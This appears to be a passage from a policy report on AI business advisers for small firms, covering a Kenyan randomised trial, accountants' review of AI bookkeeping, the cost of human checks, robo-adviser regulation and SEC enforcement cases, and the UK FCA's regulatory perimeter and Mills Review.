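Otis and colleagues changed their minds about the cause. In their February 2024 draft, they concluded that struggling owners had asked about harder problems. One struggling owner wrote that low demand was bankrupting the business, a problem no adviser could do much about, while another owner asked how to expand a cereals shop that was doing very well. But the evidence was weak, because the difference between the two groups of owners could be due to chance (*p* = 0.10).

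The revised version and the published article reject that explanation. Otis and colleagues trained a statistical model to predict from an owner's questions whether the business had been doing well. It was right 49% of the time, no better than chance, and 48% of the time with the AI's answers. With so few owners, the test could have missed small differences, but there was no sign of a large one.

Weaker and stronger owners made different changes to their businesses. The surveys had asked owners to describe recent changes, and Otis and colleagues searched the replies for mentions of discounts and advertising. Among weaker owners, 41% of those without the AI mentioned either, and having the AI raised this by 12 percentage points. The AI had no clear effect on how often stronger owners mentioned them. Stronger owners more often described changes specific to their business. One rented out gaming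 accessories in a cybercafe, and another found a way to get power during blackouts. The researchers conclude that both groups received a similar mix of good and bad suggestions, and that the weaker owners picked worse ones.

This fits the data better than the first explanation, but it is incomplete. Among stronger owners without the AI, 55% mentioned discounts or advertising, slightly more than among the weaker owners who had it. So discounts and advertising can't be harmful in general. They would have to be a bad fit for the weaker businesses in particular, and nobody measured whether any single change raised or lowered an owner's profit. Money may also have played a part, since an owner without savings can cut prices but can't buy gaming accessories. If so, some choices that look like poor judgment were made because the owner couldn't afford better ones.

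### A milk seller and a fast food owner

The online appendix contains two full conversations. In one, a milk seller from the weaker half had raised prices after a supplier did and lost customers. The AI offered five ideas, and the seller asked for more about the fifth, flexible pricing. The AI's next suggestions included a free litre with every ten and "buy one get one free".

If the seller buys milk at 50 shillings a litre and sells it at 60, ten litres earn a profit of 100 shillings. Giving away an eleventh litre would cut the profit to 50, so the seller would need twice as many of these sales to earn the same. A "buy one get one free" offer would bring in 60 shillings for milk that cost 100. The AI's ten replies contained around 50 suggestions but no question about what the seller paid or charged for a litre. After the seller tried other dairy products, couldn't find a reliable supplier,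 and reported that yoghurt hadn't worked, the AI suggested making cheese.

The owner of a fast food stall near a minibus terminus, from the stronger half, got a similar list but objected that special dishes would cost more to make and that the customers didn't have much money. The owner asked how many of them might leave, and the AI answered that this was hard to say without data. The owner later tried one new special, which brought in fair returns, and asked whether to replace the whole menu. The AI advised adding dishes one at a time.

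The researchers chose both conversations, and neither records what happened to profit, so they only illustrate the explanation. The second owner did much of the work of making the AI's general advice useful by supplying the cost of the food and the income of the customers.

### How far the result carries over

GPT-4 is several generations old, and a current model would probably ask better questions. It is less clear whether that would have prevented the losses. The suggestions weren't false, and the researchers had instructed the model to offer three to five every time. A newer model with the same instruction would still leave the choice to the owner.

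The businesses were also much younger and smaller than the shop in this report's example, and two months is a short time to judge them. Advertising costs money immediately but may take longer than two months to pay off. The owners reported their own profits, and some presumably made bookkeeping errors. These errors shouldn't favour either group unless the AI changed how people kept their records.

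It is also unclear how new AI was to these owners. According to the appendix, 36% had been using ChatGPT at least once a week, but the 2026 article reports that 80% had never used any such tool. The effect didn't detectably differ between frequent users and everyone else.

### Later studies of small firms

No one seems to have published a second randomised trial that gave ordinary small business owners an AI adviser and measured their profit. The newer results come from other kinds of study, and some suggest the opposite of what the Kenyan trial found.

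*AI as Shared Business Infrastructure* (Barwick, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied a Chinese e-commerce platform that built AI into the software its sellers use. Sellers that adopted it raised their monthly sales by 51.6% compared with similar sellers that didn't, and the smallest firms had the largest percentage gains. Sellers chose whether to adopt it, so some of the gain may reflect other differences between sellers, although a second statistical method gave similar results. The study measured sales, not profit. The contrast with Kenya makes sense because the platform's AI did specific jobs, such as writing product listings, using data from the whole platform, and sellers didn't have to pick a strategy from a list.

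JPMorganChase Institute's *Scaling up* (2026) estimated US small firms' finances after they began using AI. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Small businesses that use AI regularly made about $47,000 more*, reports that among 124,000 firms, regular users made about $47,000 more in the first year, but firms at least eight years old gained nothing. This wasn't a randomised trial, so the difference may arise because growing firms are more likely to pay for AI. It doesn't contradict the Kenyan result, because it groups firms by age and nearly all the Kenyan firms were young.

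*Improving Entrepreneurial Skills by Practicing with AI* (2026) was a randomised trial, but its participants were 52 students. Those who practised with AI scored 67.6% on a business plan, compared with 60.5% for the rest. A business plan is a piece of writing, which AI is known to help with, and no student's income depended on the results.

Other trials should provide better evidence. *Testing an LLM-Based Intervention Tool in Uganda* (Anderson, 2026) describes a trial with 332 owners in Kampala that will measure accounting practices as well as sales and profit. It runs until the end of 2027. *The impact of an AI platform advisor on informal firms in Indonesia* (2026) describes a plan to divide 600 unregistered firms into four equal groups, which will get an AI assistant, business management software, both or neither. The final survey is due in 2027. This trial may be the most useful for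 explanation tools because it could show whether AI advice works better for firms that also have software to keep their records. Trials in Tanzania and Chile are also registered, and the Chilean one is built around a short course on using AI in a small firm.

The models tested in these trials will be out of date by the time the results are published. Planned AI trials last 11 months on average, long enough to span more than three generations of models, according to *AI RCTs Are Booming*, a note from the Center for Global Development. People in the comparison group may also start using AI on their own, which would make an AI adviser look less effective than it is.

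### Helping the owner choose

Most of the safeguards in the earlier sections are meant to catch wrong answers. A fact-checker would pass a suggestion to offer discounts because it isn't factually wrong, and an owner who loses money by following it hardly fits the definition of overreliance. Suppose an AI gives five suggestions, of which one would add $5,000 to a shop's annual profit, three would change nothing and one would lose $4,000. An owner who picks one at random gains $200 on average. An owner who can spot the good idea gains $5,000, while one who picks the easiest may lose $4,000.

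Everyone in the AI group of the Kenyan trial heard a general warning at the start, but it evidently wasn't enough to protect the weaker owners. The trial can't show whether they would have done even worse without it.

The researchers' 2026 article proposes giving the AI the firm's own financial data, adding checklists and warnings about tactics that destroy profit margins, and passing high-stakes decisions to a person. These ideas are sensible, but no study appears to have tested any of them, or the three below, on owners.

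**Conditions.** An explanation tool that can read the books could attach a condition to each suggestion. If *m* is the margin (the share of the price left after paying for the goods) and *d* is the discount, the shop has to increase the number of items it sells by

*d* / (*m* − *d*)

just to earn what it did before, assuming its other costs don't change. For a 10% discount:

| Margin | Extra items the shop must sell |
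|---|---|
| 10% | No increase is enough |
| 20% | 100% |
| 30% | 50% |
| 40% | 33% |
| 50% | 25% |

The shop with the misbooked loan has a true margin of 37.5%, so it would have to sell 36% more. The tool could put it like this:

> A 10% price cut would pay only if you sold at least 36% more. You could try it on one product for two weeks and count the difference in sales before you change every price.

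The condition is reliable only if the books are accurate. With the loan still counted as sales, the margin appears to be 42% and the required increase falls to 31%. An owner who cut prices and sold 33% more would think the plan had worked but would earn less than before.

The tool could rank its suggestions, with the best fit for the business first. This would help owners who tend to take whichever suggestion is easiest, provided the tool has enough information to rank well. The AI in Kenya didn't have the milk seller's costs, so its ranking would have been a guess, though it would have looked like a recommendation.

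Showing only one or two suggestions leaves less room for a bad choice, but it also takes ideas away from owners who choose well. The cybercafe owner, for example, might never have seen the suggestion about gaming accessories. A tool could show one suggestion first and the others on request, though the stronger owners would probably be the ones who asked.

A company testing these designs would need to look at weak and strong businesses separately. In the Kenyan trial, monthly profit after the start of the trial averaged 25,987 shillings with the AI and 25,699 without it. Anyone who checked only those averages would have concluded that the adviser was harmless.

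## Accountants reviewing AI output

After the Kenyan trial, the researchers proposed that AI advisers pass high-stakes decisions to a person. For an explanation tool, that person would usually be an accountant who checks the answer before the owner acts on it. QuickBooks and Xero already point owners towards human experts. An accountant who reads only the AI's explanation may miss the shop's misbooked loan, because the explanation's figures match the books.

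No published study seems to have tested how accountants review AI explanations written for small business owners. The closest evidence comes from studies of accountants checking AI bookkeeping entries and of Canadian adults choosing investments.

### Faster books, but not necessarily correct ones

Jung Ho Choi of Stanford and Chloe Xie of MIT carried out the main study of accountants who work with generative AI. They surveyed 277 accountants and analysed hundreds of thousands of transactions from 79 small and midsize firms, according to MIT Sloan's *How generative AI can make accountants more productive*. The firms used AI accounting software that suggests a category for each transaction, with a confidence score. Accountants could accept or change the suggestion.

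| Measure | Accountants using AI, compared with others |
|---|---|
| Clients supported per week | 55% more |
| Billable hours | 21% more |
| Share of working time spent on data entry | 8.5 percentage points lower for heavy users, or about 3.5 hours a week |
| Number of different accounts used in the ledger | 12% higher |
| Time to close the month's books | 7.5 days shorter |

The billable hours figure comes from the Journal of Accountancy's *Calculating AI's impact on CPAs*. The other figures come from passages of the paper quoted in the 2025 blog post *Some good news for human accountants in the face of generative AI*. Closing the books normally took about three weeks after the end of the month, so finishing 7.5 days sooner cuts that time by roughly a third.

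Choi and Xie treat the last two rows as signs of better financial reporting. More accounts make a ledger more informative, for example by separating bonuses from ordinary wages. But neither measure shows whether the entries are right. The shop's $40,000 loan would still be recorded wrongly in a new account called "online sales", and closing the books a week earlier would only give the owner the false profit figure sooner.

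The study's registration, *Human + AI in Accounting* (Choi and Xie, 2024), notes that the firms also chose to use AI. Well-run firms may be quicker both to adopt new software and to close their books. Choi and Xie therefore ran a pilot experiment that gave AI help to randomly selected participants, who categorized transactions faster and more accurately than those without it.

### How accountants respond to a low confidence score

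Experienced accountants tended to step in when the AI's confidence score was low. Choi and Xie, quoted in CFO Dive, write that accountants with less experience might follow a suggestion despite its low score, or might make too little use of the AI's help. Murray (2025), in *AI Is Reshaping Accounting Jobs by Doing the “Boring” Stuff*, makes the stronger claim that junior staff are more likely to take the AI's output at face value even when the software flags it as uncertain.

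A one standard deviation increase in an accountant's experience was associated with 6% more use of AI for categorizing transactions and 3% less for accruals (assigning costs to the right period). Claude Fable 5 scored lowest on schedules and accruals in APEX-Accounting, so the experienced accountants were probably right to be cautious about using AI for accruals.

Experience didn't remove the problem. Accountants in general still tended to follow the AI when it suggested conflicting categories for an uncertain transaction, MIT Sloan reports. In Choi and Xie's experiment, AI help improved accuracy on average, but relying on recommendations that lacked consensus could raise the risk of error. A reviewer who accepts flagged entries adds little protection. Even a careful reviewer who checks only flagged entries would miss the shop's loan if the software had put it under sales with high confidence.

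Other research suggests that accountants can trust AI too little or too much. Gies College of Business (2026) describes experiments in which auditors who felt that their AI skills were inadequate coped by discounting good AI-supported advice. Gies College of Business (2025) reports that accountants and auditors were more likely to trust an algorithm that learns than one that stays the same, especially when the outcome was hard to predict. Xero's JAX learns from past entries, so its reviewers might trust it most on unusual transactions, where past entries help least.

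### The same suggestion from a person, an AI or both

The owner's reaction to the reviewer matters too. The Ontario Securities Commission, which regulates the province's investment markets, compared how closely people follow suggestions from a person, an AI and a person using AI. Its September 2024 report, *Artificial Intelligence and Retail Investing*, describes two rounds of the experiment with 7,771 Canadian adults in total, of whom 4,834 were in the main analysis. The researchers wrote the suggestions themselves, so the results don't depend on how good AI was in 2024.

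Participants divided an imaginary $20,000 between shares, fixed income (such as bonds) and cash. They first answered three questions about their age, attitude to risk and when they might need the money. They then got a suggestion from a person called "Alex", from Alex with the help of an AI tool, or from an AI tool called "Kai". Some suggestions were sound and others plainly unsuitable, such as putting 75% of a cautious investor's money into shares. The suggested split didn't depend on who gave it.

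People followed Alex with AI most closely. Their choices deviated from the suggestion 8.9% less than those of people advised by Alex alone, which the researchers equate to $404 of the $20,000. This difference wasn't statistically significant, because its *p*-value of 0.037 was above the threshold of 0.0125 that the researchers had set for four comparisons. Neither version of Alex differed significantly from Kai. The first round gave a similar figure, 11.0%, but this isn't independent confirmation because both calculations used the same data for the sound suggestions.

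There is better evidence that bad advice influences people whoever gives it. These are the average choices of cautious investors:

| Suggestion | Share of money suggested for shares | Share of money put into shares |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | 20% | 28% |
| None | – | 35% |
| Unsound | 75% | 45% |

The unsound suggestion led cautious investors to put about $2,000 more into shares than they did with no suggestion, although people still followed sound suggestions much more closely than unsound ones. The researchers found no sign that the effect of the source depended on whether the advice was sound. If adding a person to the AI does make people follow its advice more closely, it probably does so for bad advice as well as good.

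The participants were members of the public with imaginary money, and they had no relationship with Alex. An owner who has used the same accountant for ten years would probably trust that accountant's name much more.

### A human name without a human check

Alex was fictitious and checked nothing, so any extra influence came only from the description. A software company could try to get the same effect by writing "supported by our accountants" under every answer, even if no accountant had read it. The Ontario result is too weak to show that this would work, but the risk is serious enough to guard against.

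Companies have a reason to prefer a human name on their messages. *Client Suspicion of AI Assistance in Tax Professional Communications* cites several experiments in which people rated a message less favourably when told that AI wrote it. It also cites an industry report that 64% of accountants use AI to draft emails and adjust their tone. An owner who emails an accountant to check a chatbot's answer may therefore receive a reply that another chatbot wrote under the accountant's name.

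A real reviewer can also stop checking. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of researchers using AI to summarise academic literature, warns that people can click through a human checkpoint and leave only the appearance of oversight. After a short time with the system, 22 of the study's 63 participants reported high trust in summaries that nobody had checked. An accountant who has found no mistakes in 50 explanations may well read the next one less carefully. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) warns its members in *Accounting Research & AI* (2026) that they can rely too much on AI when they research accounting questions.

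### What accountants already tell clients about checking

Accountants have long had to make clear how much checking lies behind a set of accounts. They offer three main services, each with its own form of report:

| Service | What the accountant does | Level of assurance | US standard | International standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Arranges the owner's figures into financial statements | None | AR-C 80 | ISRS 4410 (Revised) |
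| Review | Asks questions and looks for figures that don't make sense | Limited | AR-C 90 | ISRE 2400 (Revised) |
| Audit | Tests the figures against evidence, some of it from outside the business | Reasonable, meaning high but not absolute | AU-C sections | ISA 200 and the other International Standards on Auditing |

The AICPA publishes the US standards listed here, which cover private companies. Countries can also adopt a shorter international standard for audits of less complex businesses, which applies to periods beginning on or after 15 December 2025.

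An auditor states that the accounts are fairly presented in all material respects. After a review, the accountant states only that nothing came to light to suggest that the accounts need material changes. In a compilation report, the accountant gives no opinion.

A compilation could easily miss that the shop's loan was recorded as sales, because the accountant doesn't have to verify the owner's figures. A review is more likely to catch the error. Counting the loan as sales raises the shop's margin from 37.5% to 42%, and an accountant who compares that with earlier years should ask why. The owner might then remember the loan, or might mistakenly attribute the increase to a good year. An auditor would normally test sales against invoices or bank records and ask lenders to confirm what the shop owes. An audit would therefore very likely find the loan, but it would cost far more than most shops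 of this size could justify.

### Could an explanation tool carry such a statement?

A tool can't truthfully label its answer "reviewed" or offer "limited assurance", because these terms describe an accountant's work under a professional standard. That work, like an audit, covers the financial statements but not advice based on them, such as whether the owner should hire an assistant.

In the US, an accountant who only prepares financial statements, without issuing a compilation report, is providing the lowest level of service and must normally make sure that every page states that "no assurance is provided" (AR-C 70). An AI explanation based on unchecked books should carry at least the same notice.

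That notice has the same weakness as any general disclaimer. A list of the checks behind the particular answer would be more useful:

> No accountant has checked this answer. The software matched your cash to your bank statement but did not compare your sales with your invoices or your loans with your lenders' records.

If an accountant did look at it, the tool could name the person and the work:

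> Maria Lopez, CPA, compared your sales with your bank deposits on 4 May. She did not check your stock or your unpaid bills.

A message that names the accountant who checked the entries, such as Maria Lopez, is harder to misuse than "supported by our accountants", because the owner can ask her whether it is true. The message should disappear when someone changes those entries.

It is unclear whether owners understand the three levels, and no one seems to have tested this on the smallest firms. Researchers have long written about an "expectation gap" between what the public thinks an audit covers and what auditors do. A "review" sounds thorough but gives less assurance than an audit, and "reasonable" assurance sounds middling but is the highest of the three levels. Many owners in the OECD's survey got a basic question about equity wrong, so few would probably know what limited assurance means.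 A list of completed checks avoids the terms, but an owner would still have to realise that the missing comparison of sales with invoices matters. This would be worth testing with planted errors, as in the FCA experiment.

### When a review is worth paying for

Having an accountant check every answer would be too expensive. CPA Practice Advisor's *Point, Don't Fix* recommends that accounting firms choose who reviews AI work based on the risk, the dollar value and the AI's confidence. An owner could use a similar rule to decide whether to pay for a review.

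As before, *p* is the chance that the answer is wrong and *L* is the loss from acting on it if it is. Let *C* be the accountant's fee and *r* the share of wrong answers that the accountant catches. If the owner would otherwise act on the answer, the expected cost is

*C* + *p*(1 − *r*)*L*

Suppose the owner has three options, with invented fees and success rates:

| Option | Fee | Wrong answers caught | Expected cost |
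|---|---|---|---|
| No review | $0 | 0% | *pL* |
| Quick read of the answer and the main deposits | $50 | 40% | $50 + 0.6*pL* |
| Full check against invoices and lenders' records | $500 | 90% | $500 + 0.1*pL* |

The quick read saves 0.4*pL* for $50, so it is worth buying once *pL* exceeds $125. The full check costs $450 more than the quick read and saves a further 0.5*pL*, so it is the best choice once *pL* exceeds $900. That gives the following rule:

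| Loss if the answer is wrong | 2% chance of error | 10% chance of error | 40% chance of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| $200 | No review | No review | No review |
| $3,000 | No review | Quick read | Full check |
| $30,000 | Quick read | Full check | Full check |

If the shop's $30,000 hiring decision has a 10% chance of error, acting without a review has an expected cost of $3,000. Including fees, the expected cost is $1,850 with the quick read and $800 with the full check.

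Accountants also make mistakes, and the junior accountants in Barton's study did far worse than the best AI. Suppose the accountant doing the full check wrongly rejects one in ten right answers, and each wrong rejection costs the owner $3,000 in missed profit. The expected cost rises by $270 but is still only $1,070. Wrong rejections could cancel the benefit of the check for decisions where the owner has less to lose from a wrong answer and more to gain from a right one.

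The rule saves money mainly by not sending small questions to an accountant. Suppose an owner acts on 100 answers in a year, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. A mistake would cost $200 on 80 of them, $3,000 on 18 and $30,000 on two.

| Policy | Fees | Expected losses from errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review nothing | $0 | $13,000 | $13,000 |
| Follow the rule | $1,900 | $5,440 | $7,340 |
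| Full check of everything | $50,000 | $1,300 | $51,300 |

Checking every answer costs nearly four times as much as checking none. An owner therefore has reason to be suspicious if a company selling a cheap subscription promises that an accountant fully reviews every answer.

The rule depends on an estimate of *p*, which usually comes from the tool. If the tool is poorly calibrated, the rule would select the wrong set of answers for the accountant to review. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which examines how public services can show that their AI is fit to use, cites research in which comparisons of confidence changed depending on how it was measured, even though the answers stayed the same. A cutoff that works for one tool may therefore fail for another.

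The shop's loan is the harder case because the tool may calculate correctly but fail to detect the error in the books. If it estimates the chance of error at 1%, *pL* for the hiring decision is $300, and the rule recommends only a quick read. A safer version would set a minimum of, say, 5% for any answer based on records nobody has compared with outside evidence. That raises *pL* to $1,500 and triggers the full check, however low the tool's own estimate is.

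By the same arithmetic, a review in name only can leave the owner worse off than no review. Suppose an owner without outside help checks the answer carefully and catches 20% of errors, but stops checking once an accountant's name appears on it. With a 10% chance of error, the hiring decision has an expected cost of $2,400 without the accountant. If the accountant charges $50 and catches nothing, the expected cost rises to $3,050.

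### Owners who turned to AI to save money

Many owners presumably ask AI because they don't want to pay an accountant, so a safeguard that sends them back to one may fail. Reviews costing $1,900 a year would use almost a quarter of the shop's $8,000 in the bank, and the owner won't see the losses they prevented. An owner who thinks the tool is always selling reviews may also ignore its advice when a review is needed.

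Correcting an AI error later can cost a business more than having an accountant review the output first. In a survey of accountants reported by TechRound, 31% saw AI-related errors every week, and respondents described businesses that noticed a mistake only when they received a letter from the UK tax authority. Dext, which promoted the survey, sells bookkeeping software and argues for specialist tools over general chatbots. The survey doesn't show how often an earlier review would have cost less than the correction.

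Choi and Xie's results give owners little reason to expect AI to lower accountants' fees. The accountants who used AI served more clients and also reported more billable hours, so at least some of the time they saved went into work they could charge for. Someone also has to pay for checking the AI's output. One respondent, quoted in Resourceful Finance Pro's *AI in Accounting*, wrote that AI "requires constant review and validation".

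A tool could lower the fee by sending the accountant the owner's question, the calculation, the largest deposits and the bank statements, so that the accountant doesn't spend the first hour collecting them. If this cut the price of a full check from $500 to $200, the check would become the best choice once *pL* exceeded $300 instead of $900. But the accountant must still be free to ask for other documents. A tool with no record of the shop's loan won't include the loan agreement, and an accountant who checks only what the tool sends could miss the loan too.

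## Robo-adviser regulation and the tools outside it

An accountant who reviews accounts follows a professional standard, but no such standard covers a software company whose AI explains them. The closest model is the regulation of robo-advisers, services that give investment advice by algorithm with little or no human contact. A client typically answers questions about age, savings and attitude to risk, and the service then picks a mix of funds and manages it automatically.

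Regulators wrote these rules for people investing their savings, so most explanation tools fall outside them. Companies that make these tools could still adopt many of the same safeguards voluntarily.

### What robo-advisers have to do

The SEC, the US investment regulator, published staff guidance on robo-advisers in February 2017. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis, the guidance treats robo-advisers as fiduciaries, who must put their clients' interests first. It suggests ways to comply with existing law but adds no new rules. Nothing seems to have replaced it. In 2023 the SEC proposed rules on conflicts of interest in advisers' algorithms, but dropped them in June 2025.

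*Providing digital financial product advice to retail clients* (RG 255, 2016), a guide from Australia's investment regulator, ASIC, covers the process from getting a licence to giving the advice. It was still on ASIC's website in August 2026. In the EU, investment firms must follow the suitability requirements of a law called MiFID II, and ESMA's *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II suitability requirements* explain how. The current version has applied since October 2023 and covers semi-automated tools that clients use directly.

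The main duty is suitability, meaning that advice has to fit the client's finances, goals and ability to bear losses. A firm can't transfer this duty to the client. Finance Magnates' *ESMA Updates Portfolio Management and Robo-Advisor Guidelines* reports that firms should avoid giving the impression that the client decides whether an investment is suitable, and should not ask the client to confirm that it is.

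A robo-adviser usually learns about its clients from a questionnaire. According to the National Law Review, the SEC's staff suggest that firms consider whether the questions are clear, whether they collect enough information, and what happens when answers conflict. For example, a client might say that losing any money would be a disaster and then choose the riskiest portfolio. InvestmentNews' *SEC provides robo-adviser guidance* reports that the staff recommend features such as pop-up boxes to point out the conflict. The Central Bank of Bahrain (2019) added a stricter rule, which requires firms to have a way to suspend the advice when two or more answers about risk conflict.

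Firms also have to disclose the limits of the service. The SEC's staff recommend describing the risks of using an algorithm to manage money. In the EU, firms should explain exactly how much humans are involved and whether the client can ask for a person.

RG 255 has the most detailed expectations for testing and oversight. Firms should keep records of changes to their algorithms for seven years, according to a summary on Mondaq. At least one responsible manager must meet the training standards for human advisers, Money Management reports. In its draft, ASIC also expected a human adviser to check samples of the advice, according to the law firm Allens (2016). A firm should be able to suspend the advice if it finds an error likely to cost clients money or break the law.

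### Three SEC cases

The SEC has punished several robo-advisers whose software didn't do what they had told clients it would do. Three of its orders involve different kinds of failure. None of the companies admitted or denied the findings.

Wealthfront offered tax-loss harvesting. Its software sold funds that had fallen in price and bought similar ones, so that clients could set the losses against taxable gains. At a tax rate of 20%, a $1,000 loss saves $200. But US law doesn't allow the deduction straight away if there is a wash sale, meaning that the client buys the same or a nearly identical investment within 30 days before or after the sale. Wealthfront told clients that it monitored all their accounts for trades that might trigger a wash sale. According to the SEC's December 2018 order, it didn't do this, and wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the service over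 more than three years. Wealthfront paid a $250,000 penalty, which also covered breaches of marketing rules. The order didn't require it to repay clients.

Schwab charged no advisory fee for its robo-adviser but kept between about 6% and 30% of each portfolio in cash. It told clients that a "disciplined portfolio construction methodology" determined the amount. The SEC found in a June 2022 order that, by Schwab's own analysis, the cash would lower clients' returns under most market conditions. Schwab's bank lent the cash out at a higher rate than it paid the clients. If cash earned 0.5% and the other investments earned 6%, a client with 10% of a $50,000 account in cash would give up $275 a year, and no fee would appear on the statement. Schwab agreed to pay $187 million to the clients affected.

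Betterment also offered tax-loss harvesting. The SEC found in April 2023 that between 2016 and 2019 the company changed how often its software scanned accounts without telling clients. It also failed to disclose a limitation in the program, and two coding errors stopped the software from harvesting some losses. Clients missed out on about $4 million in potential tax savings across more than 25,000 accounts. Betterment paid $9 million, which went to the affected clients.

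### Whether clients could have noticed

A careful Wealthfront client had some chance of noticing, because US brokers list disallowed losses on the yearly tax form. But the client would have needed to know what wash sales were and to remember that Wealthfront had promised to watch for them.

Betterment's clients had almost no chance of finding the error, because statements don't show trades the software failed to make and the average loss was at most $160 per account. A client would have had to work out which losses the software should have harvested and compare them with its actual trades.

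Schwab's clients could see how much cash they held, and the head of Wealthfront publicly criticised the cash policy soon after Schwab's service launched in 2015. But clients couldn't see Schwab's own analysis of what holding the cash would cost them. The shop's owner has a similar problem when a tool reports the $8,000 rise in cash without mentioning the loan.

Schwab told its shareholders that the SEC's investigation grew out of a compliance examination. It is less clear what first drew the SEC's attention to the other two companies. In all three cases, the SEC could demand internal records that no client could see. No financial regulator routinely examines a bookkeeping company's AI explanations, so errors like Betterment's could last until the company itself looked for them.

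The SEC compared what the companies promised with what their software did, so it also didn't have to prove that another algorithm would have been better. The same comparison is possible for a promise such as "we compare your sales with your bank deposits every night," but not for Xero's description of JAX as "grounded in truth."

### Which duties suit an explanation tool

| Robo-adviser duty | Version for an explanation tool | How well it transfers |
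|---|---|---|
| Suitability | Ask about the owner's savings, main customers and plans before recommending a loan or a new employee | Only to advice |
| Contradictory answers | Compare what the owner says with the books and the bank statement | Very well |
| Disclosure of limits | List the checks behind each answer and those still missing | Well, if the list is specific |
| Testing and records | Test every update on books with planted errors, and record what changed | Very well |
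| Human oversight | Have an accountant check a sample of answers | Partly |
| Suspension | Stop the affected type of answer and contact owners who received it | Very well |

Suitability matters once the tool recommends something, but not for a question such as "What was my profit?", because the answer doesn't depend on the owner's circumstances. Two shops with identical accounts might need different advice about hiring if one owner has $50,000 in savings and the other has none. A tool that lacks this information should ask for it or give only the figures. Applying the EU's ban on handing the decision back to the client would be a big change for this market. Intuit's terms, for example, make users solely responsible for what they do with the output.

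The check for contradictory answers may be the most useful of these duties for the shop. During setup, the tool could ask the owner, "Have you borrowed any money this year?" If the owner says yes but the books show no new loan, the tool can detect the conflict without understanding the $40,000 deposit. Under the SEC's approach, the tool would point out the conflict and carry on, while under Bahrain's it would withhold the coverage ratio until the owner resolved it. The stricter approach makes sense for a hiring decision but would be excessive for a question about the phone bill.

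An accountant who checks a sample of answers would catch common faults but could miss rare ones. Suppose the accountant checks 200 randomly chosen answers a month and recognises every error. If a fault affects 1% of answers, the sample has an 87% chance of containing at least one faulty answer. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is 18%. As with any review, the accountant also needs the bank and loan records.

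Suspending the tool also delays correct answers. Suppose 100,000 owners each ask one question about their coverage ratio every month, a fault makes 1% of the answers wrong, and the repair takes ten days. Leaving the tool on would produce about 333 wrong answers and 33,000 right ones. If each wrong answer costs its owner $3,000, the total loss is about $1 million, so suspension is better as long as a ten-day delay to a right answer costs an owner less than about $30. For most owners, it probably would. But the company should suspend only answers about the coverage ratio, to avoid delaying answers that the fault doesn't affect.

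The company also needs to know who received the faulty answers. The change records that RG 255 calls for would show when an error entered the software. If the company also saved each answer with the software version that produced it, it could warn the owners who received faulty answers, some of whom might not have acted on them yet.

### Why explaining accounts usually needs no authorisation

The regulatory perimeter is the line between activities that need a financial regulator's authorisation and those that don't. In the UK, a company needs authorisation if it carries out a specified activity, in relation to a specified product or investment, by way of business. Advising someone to buy a particular fund can meet that test, but telling the shop's owner that the business earned nothing doesn't, because the owner's accounts aren't an investment product. The result is similar in the US, where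 an investment adviser is someone paid to advise others about securities, such as shares and bonds.

The line depends on what the tool does, and one conversation can cross it:

| What the tool tells a UK owner | Probable position |
|---|---|
| "Your business earned nothing last year." | Outside |
| "You can't afford an assistant." | Outside |
| "Put your spare cash into this fund." | Inside, if the company built the tool to give such advice |
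| "Pay off this loan before that one." | Possibly inside, as debt counselling, if the owner is a sole trader |
| "Apply to this lender," with a link | Possibly inside, as credit broking, depending on the loan and the type of business |

A tool may also need permission for work other than explaining the statements. In the UK, a company that reads customers' bank transactions through a data link normally has to be registered with or authorised by the FCA. An owner who sees that a company is "FCA registered" could easily assume that this covers the explanation too.

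Whether general-purpose chatbots should be regulated is more disputed. The FCA treats them as outside its remit but thinks tools built specifically to give financial advice would probably fall inside it, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The lawyer Fatchett (2026) argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that this conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", though he accepts that there are real legal complications. His argument is strongest when a chatbot recommends a particular investment to a particular person. Even if he is right, explaining a shop's accounts would remain outside the FCA's remit.

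### What protects a small firm

An owner who asks about a business usually doesn't count as a consumer, which rules out much of the law that would otherwise help. But small firms do have some protection:

| | What a small firm can use | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| UK: complaints | The free Financial Ombudsman Service, if turnover is under £6.5 million and the firm has either fewer than 50 employees or a balance sheet total below £5 million | Only covers complaints about regulated services |
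| UK: borrowing | Consumer credit rules for sole traders and partnerships of two or three people, generally on business loans up to £25,000 | Doesn't cover limited companies |
| UK: contracts | The Unfair Contract Terms Act 1977, under which a standard term limiting liability generally has to be reasonable | The owner may have to go to court |
| UK: advertising | Rules against misleading advertising to businesses | Covers claims made in advertising, not individual answers |
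| US: refused credit | The right to reasons under Regulation B | Covers the lender's decision, not a tool's prediction |
| US: deception | Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which the Commission also uses to protect small businesses | Owners can't sue under it themselves |

The Consumer Rights Act 2015, the main UK consumer law, protects individuals acting wholly or mainly outside their trade or business. A sole trader who pays for a chatbot mostly for personal use and occasionally asks it about the business might still qualify, but almost certainly wouldn't when asking the same question in QuickBooks. In the US, most of the CFPB's powers cover only products for personal, family or household use.

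If the shop's owner lost $30,000 by hiring an assistant because of a false profit figure, none of this would offer an easy way to recover the money. The ombudsman would probably have no power over an unregulated explanation. The owner could sue for breach of contract or negligence, but would have to overcome terms that limit liability to about a year's fees. The software company would also point out, correctly, that the error was in the owner's books.

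### The Mills Review

On 6 July 2026, the FCA published *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on how AI could change financial services for ordinary customers by 2030. Sheldon Mills, an FCA executive director, led the review at the request of the regulator's board. It drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 consumers.

Mills concludes that the overall framework is sound but that general-purpose AI increasingly shapes people's financial decisions from outside the regulatory perimeter. About 26% of consumers trusted tools such as ChatGPT for financial advice, while about 9% used traditional regulated advice. A regulated firm that gives a personal recommendation must meet suitability rules, but a chatbot can influence the same decision without having to meet them. Paid placement and referral fees could also give an AI company a reason to favour one product.

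Mills therefore recommended that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose AI outside the perimeter within three to six months, or by 6 January 2027 at the latest. Based on the results, the FCA would change its guidance, leave things as they are, or ask the government to move the perimeter, which only the Treasury can do. Some coverage overstated the recommendation. For example, *Report issued by the Mills Review*, a summary by the law firm A&O Shearman, says that the FCA "will" conduct the review.

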